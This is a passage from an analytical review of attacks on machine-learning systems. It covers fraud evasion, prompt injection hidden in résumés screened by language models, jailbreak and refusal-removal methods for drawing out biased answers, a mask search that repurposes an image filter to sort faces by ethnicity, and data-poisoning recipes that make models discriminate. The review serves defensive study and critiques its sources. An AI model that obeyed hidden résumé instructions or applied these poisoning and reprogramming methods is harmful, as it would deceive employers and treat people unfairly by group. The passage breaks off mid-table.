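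The attacks also differ from real loan fraud. FGSM could move each feature by up to a tenth of its range. The median income in the raw data is $64,000, but one income is $8.7 million, so a change of a tenth of the income range could be implausibly large, depending on how many extreme values the cleaning removed. A lender can also check card balances with a credit bureau. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully represent verification or borrowers' incentives, and they recommend plausibility checks and outside verification alongside adversarial training.

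### When every query is an attempted fraud

Someone using a stolen card can test transactions only on the real system, which may block the card. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed around this restriction. It divides the features of a transaction into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those they know but can't change; and those they can't see, such as the card's spending history.

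The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with no data and learns by trial and reward. The program picks values for the features it controls, submits the transaction, and gets a reward if the payment goes through. It then adjusts its choices for the next card. The altered transactions don't have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few that the system ranks as most suspicious.

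For comparison, Lunghi and colleagues tested mimicry, a form of impersonation in which the fraudster fits a simple statistical model to 1,000 genuine transactions and draws new ones from it. A larger sample made hardly any difference. The table gives the success rates on simulated card data. The percentages for the learning attack are averages over all attempts up to that point.

| Detector | What the fraudster controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
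|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Transaction details only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Transaction details only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

In the second row, 4,000 attempts raised the attack's success only about ten percentage points above the 18% of ordinary frauds that the random forest already missed. Features computed from the histories of the card and the shop terminal protected the forest, because the fraudster could neither see nor change them. The same features did not protect the neural network, although it caught ordinary fraud almost equally well. A bank that compared the two detectors only on past fraud would therefore have had no reason to prefer the forest.

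The forest did less well on real data, a set of about 250,000 European card payments from 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half of them hidden, the learning attack averaged 64% over 4,000 attempts, against 34% for mimicry. However, the published dataset disguises what its features mean, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which ones the fraudster controlled. They may have given the fraudster control over something like the card's history.

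Making four thousand attempts would require many stolen cards. In the simulation with the random forest and full control, 85% of the first 300 transactions failed. If a bank retrained its detector on those failures, the attacker would have to adapt to the new version. Lunghi and colleagues mention such updates, but their experiments used fixed detectors.

### Hidden text in résumés

A job applicant has more freedom than a borrower, because a résumé is free text and the applicant writes all of it. Many employers now have a language model read résumés first, which makes prompt injection possible. A recruiter can't see tiny or white text in a PDF, but software extracts it regardless of how it looks and passes it to the model.

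*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often job applicants use prompt injection in their résumés. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, with names and contact details removed. One set contains 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other contains 113,405 from several employers' applicant tracking systems, dated July 2019 to December 2025.

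Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text in résumés. The first applies rules to the PDF to find text that is very small, is close to the background colour or leaves almost no ink on the rendered page. It sends any suspicious passage to a language model, which judges whether somebody hid it on purpose. The second gives a model the page images and the extracted text and asks what appears only in the text. Both detectors gave results for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

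| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Really contained hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-comparing detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

About 86% of the first detector's alarms were correct, compared with about 93% of the second's. The false alarms included decorative text, watermark fragments, and visible text that the second detector reported as hidden. The first detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the second takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents, so Zhang and colleagues used the first for the full collection.

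The detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1%, with rates of 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which is too strong because the count includes false alarms. If 86% of the flags are correct across the whole set, the figure falls to 0.9%. The true rate could also be much higher. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no missed cases, but up to about 3% of unflagged résumés could still be misses. That would mean some 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151, compared with roughly 720 found. About 1% is a reasonable estimate, with a wide margin of error that lies mostly on the upper side.

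The rate of such résumés peaked and then declined, although the paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because applications grew faster than the rate fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the decline, but they did not test either explanation.

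### Most of it contains no instruction

In the matching product, 90.5% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden professional content, and in the tracking systems 95.7% did. Lists of skills were the most common kind, followed by things like invented experience and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants rarely wrote a command telling the model to ignore its task, which is how security researchers usually picture prompt injection. Roughly 140 résumés in the whole collection, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. About 60% of those combined several known techniques, and none used the machine-optimised strings of odd characters that feature in much academic work.

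Hiding extra skills in a résumé is closer to false reporting than to hijacking a model. Résumés already contained hidden skills in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, and the tactic can work on any software that counts keywords. Zhang and colleagues note that current systems often sort a résumé into fields and match keywords before a language model makes any judgement, so an extra skill would count at that stage but a hidden command would be lost.

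General-purpose detectors of prompt injection look for commands, so they can miss hidden text that contains none. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden manipulation. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms was correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés. A hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one, so a detector can tell them apart only if it checks how the page displays the text.

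In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.29% of applicants in Asia and 1.23% in Europe, compared with 1.01% in North America. Zhang and colleagues urge caution about these differences and warn against using them to prejudge anyone. Still, an employer who automatically rejects every flagged résumé would turn away some groups slightly more often, and some of the rejected applicants would only have chosen a template with decorative text.

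### Does it work?

Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview. Two sets of laboratory experiments give part of the answer, but both used language models older than the ones employers can now buy.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. One or more résumés contained an added sentence that gave no new qualifications but either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them. When all ten candidates had the same experience and only one résumé contained such a sentence, the results differed sharply between the two models.

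| Model | Added sentence | Average places gained | Share of rounds with any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 60% |

Equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so one who cheated and always came first would gain 4.5 places on average. On DeepSeek, the sentence raised the cheating candidate by nearly that much.

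The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated, and was close to zero once about 80% did. Ranks are zero-sum, so this can happen even if the model is as easy to fool as before. If k of the ten equal candidates cheat and the model puts all of them on top, their average gain is (10 − k) / 2 places, which is 4.5 for one cheat, 1 for eight and 0 for ten. With eight cheats, the two honest candidates could each lose about four places. Employers who monitored only how much cheats gained would miss this loss and think the problem was going away.

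Cheating is rare in practice. If about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, most small groups of applicants include at most one résumé with hidden text, and Baxi and colleagues found the largest effect in this situation.

Baxi and colleagues also tested a mixed group of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. On DeepSeek, an instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places on average. A gain that size would move a candidate from last to between third and fourth, ahead of people with twice the experience. On GPT-4o-mini, the gain was 2.6 places, and praise alone did nothing for the less experienced group. The researchers say weaker candidates "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which fits the GPT-4o-mini results better than the DeepSeek results.

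Most real cheats use hidden skills rather than sentences like these two. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested hidden skills too, in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They had models rate the candidates in 150 pairs of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if the rating rose. They placed the hidden material at four positions in the profile, and the table shows the average across these positions.

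| Model | Instruction | Invented experience | Hidden keywords | False change to the job's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |

The last two rows show the same model. Letting it reason for longer before answering cut the attack success rate from about 95% to about 20%, a bigger difference than most of those between companies. The hidden text in the last column claims that the employer has relaxed the requirements, and this was the strongest attack on most models.

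Hidden keywords, the method real applicants use most, were the least effective. Either the applicants are wasting their effort or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the keywords work on simpler software that runs before the language model. Some of the keyword successes may also be due to chance, because Mu and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, under which a model can give different ratings to the same résumé.

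To test whether attacks promote clearly unsuitable candidates, Mu and colleagues had three people with hiring experience judge 61 pairs. All three rejected the candidate in only 19. The models rejected 94.7% of those candidates without an attack, but with one they raised 42.2% to a potential or strong match. The sample is small, and the average includes the very weak minimal-reasoning settings.

Models also disagreed about honest candidates. On the same 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model would affect the decision more than any hidden text.

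Mu and colleagues tried two defences. One adds a rule to the model's instructions telling it to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, called FIDS, trains the model on ordinary conversations with unrelated instructions inserted, so it learns to point out text that doesn't belong.

| Defence | Average attack success | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46.2% |
| Added rule | 32% | 33.7% |
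| FIDS | 27% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16% | 26.8% |

The added rule did almost nothing against false changes to the job's requirements, which still succeeded in 81% of cases. Using both defences cut that to 41%, but the model then accepted about two-fifths fewer of the candidates who had hidden nothing, a drop of 19.4 percentage points. Mu and colleagues also recommend converting résumés to plain text and removing invisible content before the model reads them, so that the model doesn't have to decide who is cheating.

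## Can queries alone draw discriminatory outputs from a model?

Using queries alone to make a model discriminate is harder than using them to get a better decision for oneself, as a job applicant might try to do by hiding text in a résumé. Queries don't change a deployed model, so submitting many strange loan applications won't make the lender's formula treat the next customer differently. However, an outsider can look for inputs to which the model responds differently depending on someone's ethnicity, age or sex. Such inputs can turn a harmless image classifier into a tool for sorting people by ethnicity, or make a language model produce prejudiced text that the public will blame on the operator.

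### How a classifier's score comes to depend on ethnicity

A neural network that classifies images first turns a photograph into a long list of numbers describing its colours, textures and shapes, then computes its final score from that list. Training rewards a correct final score but doesn't remove information about skin colour or age from the list, and some of that information may help with the intended task. In 2020, Song and Shmatikov called this overlearning, meaning that models learn attributes nobody trained them to recognise.

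An attacker with black-box access can see only the score, not the list, so the attack depends on the scores differing between groups. Suppose a filter for indecent photographs gives ordinary portraits an average "unsafe" probability of 0.02 in one group and 0.03 in another. It labels all of them safe, so nobody notices the difference. If an attacker finds a tint that raises the averages to 0.4 and 0.6, the filter may label most portraits in the first group safe and most in the second unsafe, in which case the label carries information about the person's group.

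### A photo filter that sorts faces

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) wrote a program that searches for such alterations. They call the attack Backdoor-as-a-Service. The attacker builds a wrapper, a small program that sits in front of someone else's endpoint. The wrapper takes a portrait, applies a fixed pattern of changes called a mask, sends the result to the endpoint and translates the answer into a racial label. For example, "safe" might mean that the person is Black, and "unsafe" white.

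The name is a little misleading, because the attacker does not change the model. The attack is closer to adversarial reprogramming, in which researchers add the same pattern to every input to make a classifier of everyday objects recognise handwritten digits instead.

The program finds a mask by imitating evolution. It starts with 32 random masks, each of which divides the image into rectangles and changes their brightness, colour, compression or geometry. It applies every mask to 400 images from each group and sends the altered images to the classifier. It then ranks the masks by how confidently the classifier gives each group its intended label, with a small deduction for complicated masks. It keeps the four best unchanged, fills the other places by combining parts of successful masks and altering some at random, and starts the next round. Every 50 rounds it replaces a fifth of the images,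 so that a mask can't succeed just by fitting one sample.

Cerreta and Costa first tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They tried to make it distinguish the letter A from the letter B by answering 4 for A and 8 for B. The best mask reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two letters) of 0.9645 on 2,000 test examples. A handwritten A can look like a 4, and a B like an 8, so the network might achieve some of this accuracy without a mask. The test still shows that the attack doesn't depend on prejudice in the training data, since a set of digits contains none, and any consistent difference between two kinds of image may be enough.

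The second target was a commercial classifier from Falcons.ai that labels images as normal or not safe for work. Cerreta and Costa used 8,000 labelled portraits from a public collection, split evenly between the two groups in each task, and kept 7,000 for the search. They ran the search three times for each trait and combined the three masks in a weighted vote.

| Groups to separate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Vote of all three |
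|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 73% | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| Aged up to 25 and over 25 | 65% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Male and female | 66% | 66% | 64% | 69% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Each single-run result comes from 500 test portraits, so chance could move it three or four percentage points either way. Even the weakest masks therefore did better than guessing, but not by enough to be much use on one person. Ethnicity may have been the easiest trait because the masks alter brightness and colour, and skin tones differ in both.

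An accuracy of 86% is also less impressive outside a balanced test set. The best single mask recognised about 88% of the Black faces and 84% of the white ones. In a crowd of 100 Black people and 900 white people, it would label about 88 Black people and 140 white people as Black, so most people with that label would be white.

### How far the black-box claim holds

Each round of the search sends 25,600 queries (32 masks, two groups, 400 images), so 1,000 rounds would take 25.6 million, though Cerreta and Costa put the usual total at around 10 million. They ran the classifier on their own graphics card with no limit on queries, and a search took about five hours. Sending 25.6 million queries in that time would mean roughly 1,400 a second. At ten queries a second through somebody else's endpoint, the same number would take about 30 days, and the operator might notice the traffic, which Cerreta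 and Costa did not test. Once the attacker has a mask, sorting each further face takes only one query. Mild changes to the incoming image, such as blurring or recompression, lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

The search also used the classifier's confidence scores. If the endpoint returned only labels, the attacker could count how many of the 400 images in each group received the intended label. That count is a coarser signal, and nobody has shown that it would be enough to guide the search.

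A more basic problem is that the attack, as described, isn't fully black-box. The program uses saliency maps to find the parts of an image that most affect the score, and alters those parts more often. Cerreta and Costa take their mapping method from a 2014 paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. It uses the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, and computing that gradient normally requires the model's parameters. A black-box attacker could estimate it by changing one value at a time, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so mapping 100 images would take about 15 million queries. Building the maps on a surrogate model, or searching without them, might avoid these queries.

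It is also unclear who would want the wrapper. Someone with 7,000 labelled portraits and a graphics card could train their own ethnicity classifier, and it would probably be better. An attacker might still prefer the wrapper because it uses the operator's computers and because the operator may get the blame if the sorting is discovered. The wrapper does not change the filter's decisions for ordinary users, so discrimination occurs only if somebody acts on the wrapper's answers.

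Cerreta and Costa wonder whether the same search could reveal bias in a model. In 12 runs on ethnicity, every mask made the classifier label white faces as unsafe, which might mean that its training data contained too many white people in indecent pictures. They say this isn't proof, and it may not even be evidence. The formula that ranks the masks assigns a label to each group before the search begins, so if they used the same assignment every time, the masks would agree whatever the training data contained.

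### The same disturbance can hurt one group more

A model can also discriminate under attack even if no one targets a particular group. Suppose an error or tampering lowers each applicant's income in the lender's records by 10 thousand, which reduces every logit by 0.4. A borrower whose logit was 0.8 is still approved, but one whose logit was 0.2 is now declined.

Even if the disturbance is the same for everyone, a group loses more loans when a larger share of its approved borrowers are near the threshold. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 600 in the comparison group and 570 in the protected group, an adverse impact ratio of 0.95. If 5% of the comparison group's approvals and 20% of the protected group's are within 0.4 of the threshold, the disturbance reduces approvals to 570 and 456, and the ratio falls to 0.80.

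*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews research on this kind of unequal robustness. One finding is that fairness interventions can reduce the average distance between training examples and the decision boundary, which makes those examples easier to push across it. The groups that an intervention was meant to help can become the more vulnerable ones. Adversarial training can also widen differences in accuracy, but much of that evidence compares output classes, such as kinds of object in a picture, and a gap between classes is not necessarily a gap between groups of people. Cerreta and Costa cite more direct evidence from Zeng and colleagues (2023), in which malicious changes to photographs made facial attribute recognition less fair.

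An outsider who can only submit their own application can't cause the loss of income in the example, because that requires access to a source the lender relies on for many people, such as a credit bureau's files. But outsiders can still benefit from unequal robustness. A declined applicant close to the threshold needs only a small lie to be approved, so evasion may be easier in some groups than in others.

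### Pressing language models for prejudice

An outsider can try to draw discriminatory outputs from a language model just by asking it questions. Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, wrote 200 questions about age, disability, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation, wealth and some combinations of these. Each question asks the model to pick one of two groups, either as an answer or to fill a gap in a sentence. In one, a rich white person and a poor Black person are looking at watches in an expensive shop, an employee is keeping an eye on one of them, and the model is asked which. "Impossible to tell" isn't an option, but the model can refuse or write an answer that favours neither.

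The researchers then made 21 altered versions of each question, three for each of seven kinds of pressure, which brought the set, called CLEAR-Bias, to 4,400 prompts. Another model sorted the answers into refusals, even-handed answers, stereotypes and reversed stereotypes.

The resulting safety score is the average of two parts, each running from 0 to 1. The first is the share of answers that refuse or favour neither group, and the second rises as stereotyped and reverse-stereotyped answers become more evenly balanced. Cantini and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as safe. This is a low bar, because a model that always picked a group at random would get 0 on the first part and about 1 on the second, for an overall score of about 0.5.

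| Model | Score without attack | Score after attacks | Average effect of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.16 | −37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.57 | 0.27 | −34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | −10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.35 | −2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.39 | +13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.31 | −17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −45% |
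| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.35 | −14% |

A tenth model, GPT-4o mini, scored about 0.2 without any attack and below 0.5 in every category. Cantini and colleagues attacked a model only in categories where it had scored at least 0.5, so they did not attack GPT-4o mini.

The "after attacks" column makes the attacks look more reliable than they are, because it keeps the worst result of any attack for each category. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.39 even though the average attack made its answers safer. With only 20 basic questions per category, some attack will usually lower the score by chance. The average in the last column better reflects what one attempt achieves, but someone who can try every attack and keep the best answer will do better than that.

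Translating the question into a language with little training data lowered scores the most, by 34% on average. Telling the model not to refuse or apologise lowered them by 30%, and putting an unrelated task before the question lowered them by 29%. Offering a reward lowered them by only 5%, and asking the model to play a character by 4%.

Scores also differed by subject. Before any attack, the models averaged 0.70 on religion and 0.65 on sexual orientation, but only 0.31 on wealth, 0.25 on disability and 0.24 on age. Fine-tuning a model for a specialised job can worsen its score. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.46, while a version that other developers had adapted for medicine averaged 0.28 on the same questions.

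The judging is also a source of error. DeepSeek V3 served as the judge because it agreed most closely with human labels, but it still misjudged about 13% of the labelled answers. It was also one of the models tested.

### When the patient's identity changes the advice

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions closer to real use. Each model received 415 medical cases, each with a clinical note, the patient's own words and a multiple-choice question about topics such as urgency or treatment. The model answered each question five times, and its most common answer became the reference. Another model then made the change to the case that it predicted was most likely to alter the answer, and the researchers recorded whether the most common answer changed.

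| What changed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| An added sentence invited an error of judgement | 81.1% |
| The patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity, such as ethnicity, income or sexuality | 24.0% |
| The patient's language or style | 23.9% |

The largest figure, 81%, has little to do with discrimination. The added sentences manipulated the output by appealing to things like a senior colleague's opinion or a memorable recent case, which could sway a model whoever the patient was. In their discussion, Pan and colleagues attribute the 81% to "simple cognitive or demographic cues", but changing the patient's identity altered only 24.0% of answers.

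That 24.0% is still a serious figure if the changes are unjustified, but the test can't show that they are. It counted any change in the chosen option, whether it would have left the patient better or worse off. Some changes may be medically justified, since a doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer. Physicians also picked or wrote the cases to bring out bias, so the rate in ordinary cases is probably lower.

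The experiment also needed a control, because language models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. Pan and colleagues repeated their robustness tests to check that the results were stable, but they did not repeat their bias tests. A useful control would replace the patient's identity with an irrelevant detail, much as Nassiri and colleagues compared their attack on network traffic with random noise. If an irrelevant detail changed 20% of answers, a rate of 24% for identity would be weak evidence of bias. If it changed only 2%, most of the 24% would be due to identity.

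### What a refusal can hide

A model that refuses to choose between groups scores well on most bias tests, even if it would choose unfairly when it did answer. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tried to uncover the biases that refusals hide by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. This requires access to the model's parameters, so an outsider can't do it through an endpoint.

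The method records the model's internal activity, a list of numbers, on harmful and on harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. The researchers then remove the part of the activity that lies along this direction. If the activity were just two numbers and the first measured the tendency to refuse, changing (3, 1) to (0, 1) would remove that tendency and leave the rest unchanged.

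Himelstein and colleagues put 4,800 questions to ten models whose parameters anyone can download. Each question asked which of ten groups a description fits best. The descriptions included a strong job candidate, a fraudster and, as a neutral comparison, a person who drinks water. A question counted as answered if any of several attempts named exactly one group. With the change, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 94.3% of the questions, up from 12.9%, and named Muslims disproportionately often in connection with terrorism. Llama 3.1 8B named Black people as likely reoffenders in about 56% of its answers, where an even split would give 10%.

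Himelstein and colleagues argue that removing refusals reveals preferences that were already there. To check that their method doesn't add bias, they ran a standard bias test on Llama 3.1 8B with and without it, and the scores hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the refusal rate in that test also hardly changed, falling from 73% to 69%, so any bias the method added would have had little effect on the scores.

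### Bias or compliance?

An answer given under pressure may reflect a prejudice that also affects the model's ordinary decisions, or the model may only have been following instructions. The CLEAR-Bias results are evidence against the second explanation. If models picked a group only because the question demanded one, they should reverse the stereotype about as often as they repeat it. But before any attack, the ten models gave stereotyped answers to between 33% and 78% of the questions and reversed ones to between 2% and 7%, so something in their training pushes them toward the stereotype.

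However, the models may have learned about other people's prejudice. Someone who has read about discrimination in shops might say that the employee is watching the poor Black customer, and mean it as criticism of the employee. Other questions leave less room for this reading, such as which group always keeps itself clean, rich white people or poor Black people.

Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) can also create bias of their own. Himelstein and colleagues prepared the same kind of jailbreak twice from the same training examples, and the two versions produced clearly different patterns of favoured groups. The patterns should have matched if jailbreaks only uncovered existing preferences. The researchers note that Jung, Lee and colleagues had seen similar effects in *FLEX*, a benchmark for fairness under hostile instructions.

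Some tests go further and attribute invented statements to the model. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner gave 11 models conversations in which the model appeared to have made a prejudiced claim, then checked whether it would reject biased follow-up questions. Anyone who can write the conversation history sent to an endpoint can do the same. A model that goes along with the invented claim may be staying consistent with its apparent earlier statement, and might never have made the claim unprompted.

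None of this matters to an attacker who wants an embarrassing screenshot, because the words will look bad whatever produced them. For a lender or hospital, a better test is to send the same case through the normal service twice, changing only the person's group, and compare the results with those from irrelevant changes. Pan and colleagues' identity test comes closest to this, although it lacks the comparison with irrelevant changes.

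None of these language-model results covers a model released in 2026. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for measuring bias, but tests it on four models from 2023 and 2024, one of which also served as judge. The older comparisons show no clear trend that could be extended to newer models. In CLEAR-Bias, GPT-4o scored 0.46 without attack, up from 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its score fell less under attack. Phi-4 also scored higher than its predecessor, Phi-3, but the average attack made Phi-4's answers about 9% less safe, whereas it had made Phi-3's about 50% safer. Cantini and colleagues think more capable models may be easier to attack in some ways because they understand disguised or indirect instructions that earlier models failed to follow.

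## How can a model be altered so that it discriminates?

To make the lender's formula treat later applicants differently, someone has to change the data used to build it, the feedback the lender uses to update it, or the code that computes the scores.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What an outsider with only an endpoint can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Permission to add, edit or select records, or to decide their labels | Their own record, if the lender retrains on its customers |
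| User feedback | An ordinary account | Their own messages and ratings, as many as the service accepts |
| Production code | Permission to change the code on the server | Nothing, unless they break in |

### What a fairness poisoning attack aims for

Most research on poisoning concerns attacks that make a model less accurate, which an owner is likely to notice. An attack on fairness tries to widen the gap between groups while accuracy stays close to normal:

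maximise gap(model trained on D and P) subject to |P| ≤ ε × |D| and accuracy ≥ normal accuracy − tolerance

D is the clean training data, P is the set of records the attacker adds, and ε limits the size of P relative to D. An ε of 0.1 allows one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, or about 9% of the combined data. An ε of 1 allows half of the combined data to be poisoned.

One measure of the gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. Another common measure, the equalised-odds gap, compares approval rates among people with the same true outcome. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people who will repay in one group and 70% in the other, and 30% and 25% of the people who will default. The differences are 0.10 and 0.05, and the equalised-odds gap is the larger of the two, 0.10.

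### Seven wrong labels

An attacker can also change existing records. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a decision tree that also uses the applicant's postal district. One leaf contains 100 past borrowers from a few districts, of whom 56 repaid. The tree estimates a repayment probability of 0.56 for applicants in that leaf, so it approves them all. An employee then changes seven of the 56 records from "repaid" to "defaulted". If the retrained tree keeps the same leaves, the estimate falls to 0.49 and the tree declines every applicant in that leaf.

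Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. Because the groups tend to live in different places, the leaf receives 120 applicants from the protected group and 20 from the comparison group.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the protected group | 570 | 450 |
| Approved in the comparison group | 600 | 580 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The tree's accuracy in this leaf falls from 56% to 44%. The leaf contains only 140 of the 2,000 applicants, so overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

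The attack takes only seven label changes because the leaf was already close to the threshold. In a leaf where 90 of 100 borrowers had repaid, the employee would have to change 41 labels. Changing seven labels would barely affect the lender's original formula, which was fitted to thousands of borrowers.

### Placing false records next to real ones

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, automated the choice of records. Their anchoring attack picks a real person and adds false records from the same group with nearly the same details but the opposite label. It adds false records of defaulters around creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group, and false records of good payers around people in the advantaged group who are poor credit risks. One version picks its targets at random. Another picks people with many similar neighbours,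 so that each false record affects more people.

The other method, the influence attack, copies two records and repeatedly adjusts the copies to make the model produce more errors and to make its scores depend more strongly on group membership. Both methods keep the false records within the range that an anomaly detector would accept.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attacks on German credit records, COMPAS records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected trait. The influence attack widened the gaps most. An older attack designed to reduce accuracy did that very well but affected fairness much less, so an attacker who wants a discriminatory model needs a method designed to produce one. Mehrabi and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

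### Why fairness constraints can make poisoning easier

Some developers train models under a fairness constraint, a rule that limits the gap between groups in the training data. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that an attacker can exploit this rule to attack the model.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean records, and 100 of them are in the smallest subgroup, which consists of people in the smaller group with the rarer outcome. The attacker adds 100 misleading records to this subgroup. These may have little effect on ordinary training, since they are only 9% of the data. Under an equalised-odds constraint, however, the error rate in the subgroup has to match the rate among people with the same outcome in the other group. Half of the subgroup's records are now misleading, so a model that gets them all wrong has an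 error rate of at least 50% there. It must either fit the false pattern or make far more mistakes about the other group.

In the experiments, unconstrained models got almost none of the poisoned records right. Constrained models got about 20% right at an ε of 0.1 and almost 40% at 0.2, which made them less accurate on real people. At 0.2, they were about as accurate as a model that always gives the most common answer.

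The attacker can use genuine loan applications. In the weaker version of the attack, they only choose which ones to add, as an employee who assembles a dataset might. In the stronger version, they can also reverse labels, as a loan officer might if the model later learns from the officer's decisions. The table shows the equalised-odds gap on new COMPAS cases at an ε of 0.1, with race as the protected trait.

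| Largest gap allowed in training | No attack | Selected genuine records | Selected records, labels reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The strictest constraint produced the largest gap under attack, but the rows don't all show the same attack. Chang and colleagues attacked the constrained models with a method designed to exploit the constraint, and the unconstrained model with a simpler one that only reduces accuracy. When they used the simpler method on the constrained models too, the gaps were between 0.13 and 0.30, mostly no worse than the unconstrained model's. The constraint is a weakness mainly when the attacker knows about it and designs the attack to exploit it. In these experiments, the attacker knew the constraint and had the clean data and the training settings.

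Chang and colleagues also removed hard-to-classify records from the clean and test data and let the attacker choose from them, which may have made the attack look stronger than it would be on ordinary data. Still, their results are evidence against the suggestion in Hall's O'Reilly post that fair models may be less susceptible to discriminatory poisoning, although Chang and colleagues did not test the kinds of fair model Hall had in mind.

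### The "Adversarial Bias" attack of 2025

Chan and Tong (2025) prove in *Adversarial Bias* that an attacker with unlimited poisoned records can force a naive Bayes classifier to be as unfair as possible, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

Naive Bayes scores each outcome by multiplying how common it is by how often each of the applicant's details occurs among people with that outcome. Suppose the data contains 100 good payers and 100 defaulters, and half of each come from group A. Belonging to group A then favours neither outcome. The attacker adds 900 good payers from group A and 900 defaulters from group B, with all their other details chosen at random. Now 950 of the 1,000 good payers belong to group A, but only 50 of the 1,000 defaulters do, so membership favours "good payer" by 19 to 1. Adding more such records raises this ratio without limit, and their random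 details dilute the influence of every other attribute until the prediction depends only on the group.

The practical attack needs fewer records. The attacker trains a surrogate model, finds real people whose predicted outcome differs from the one the attacker wants for their group, adds copies of their records with the desired label, and retrains. The attacker builds 100 candidate datasets this way and keeps the one with the best balance between unfairness and accuracy.

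Chan and Tong used the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues, again with gender as the protected trait. The table shows their results at an ε of 1. Each cell lists the change in the equalised-odds gap, then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
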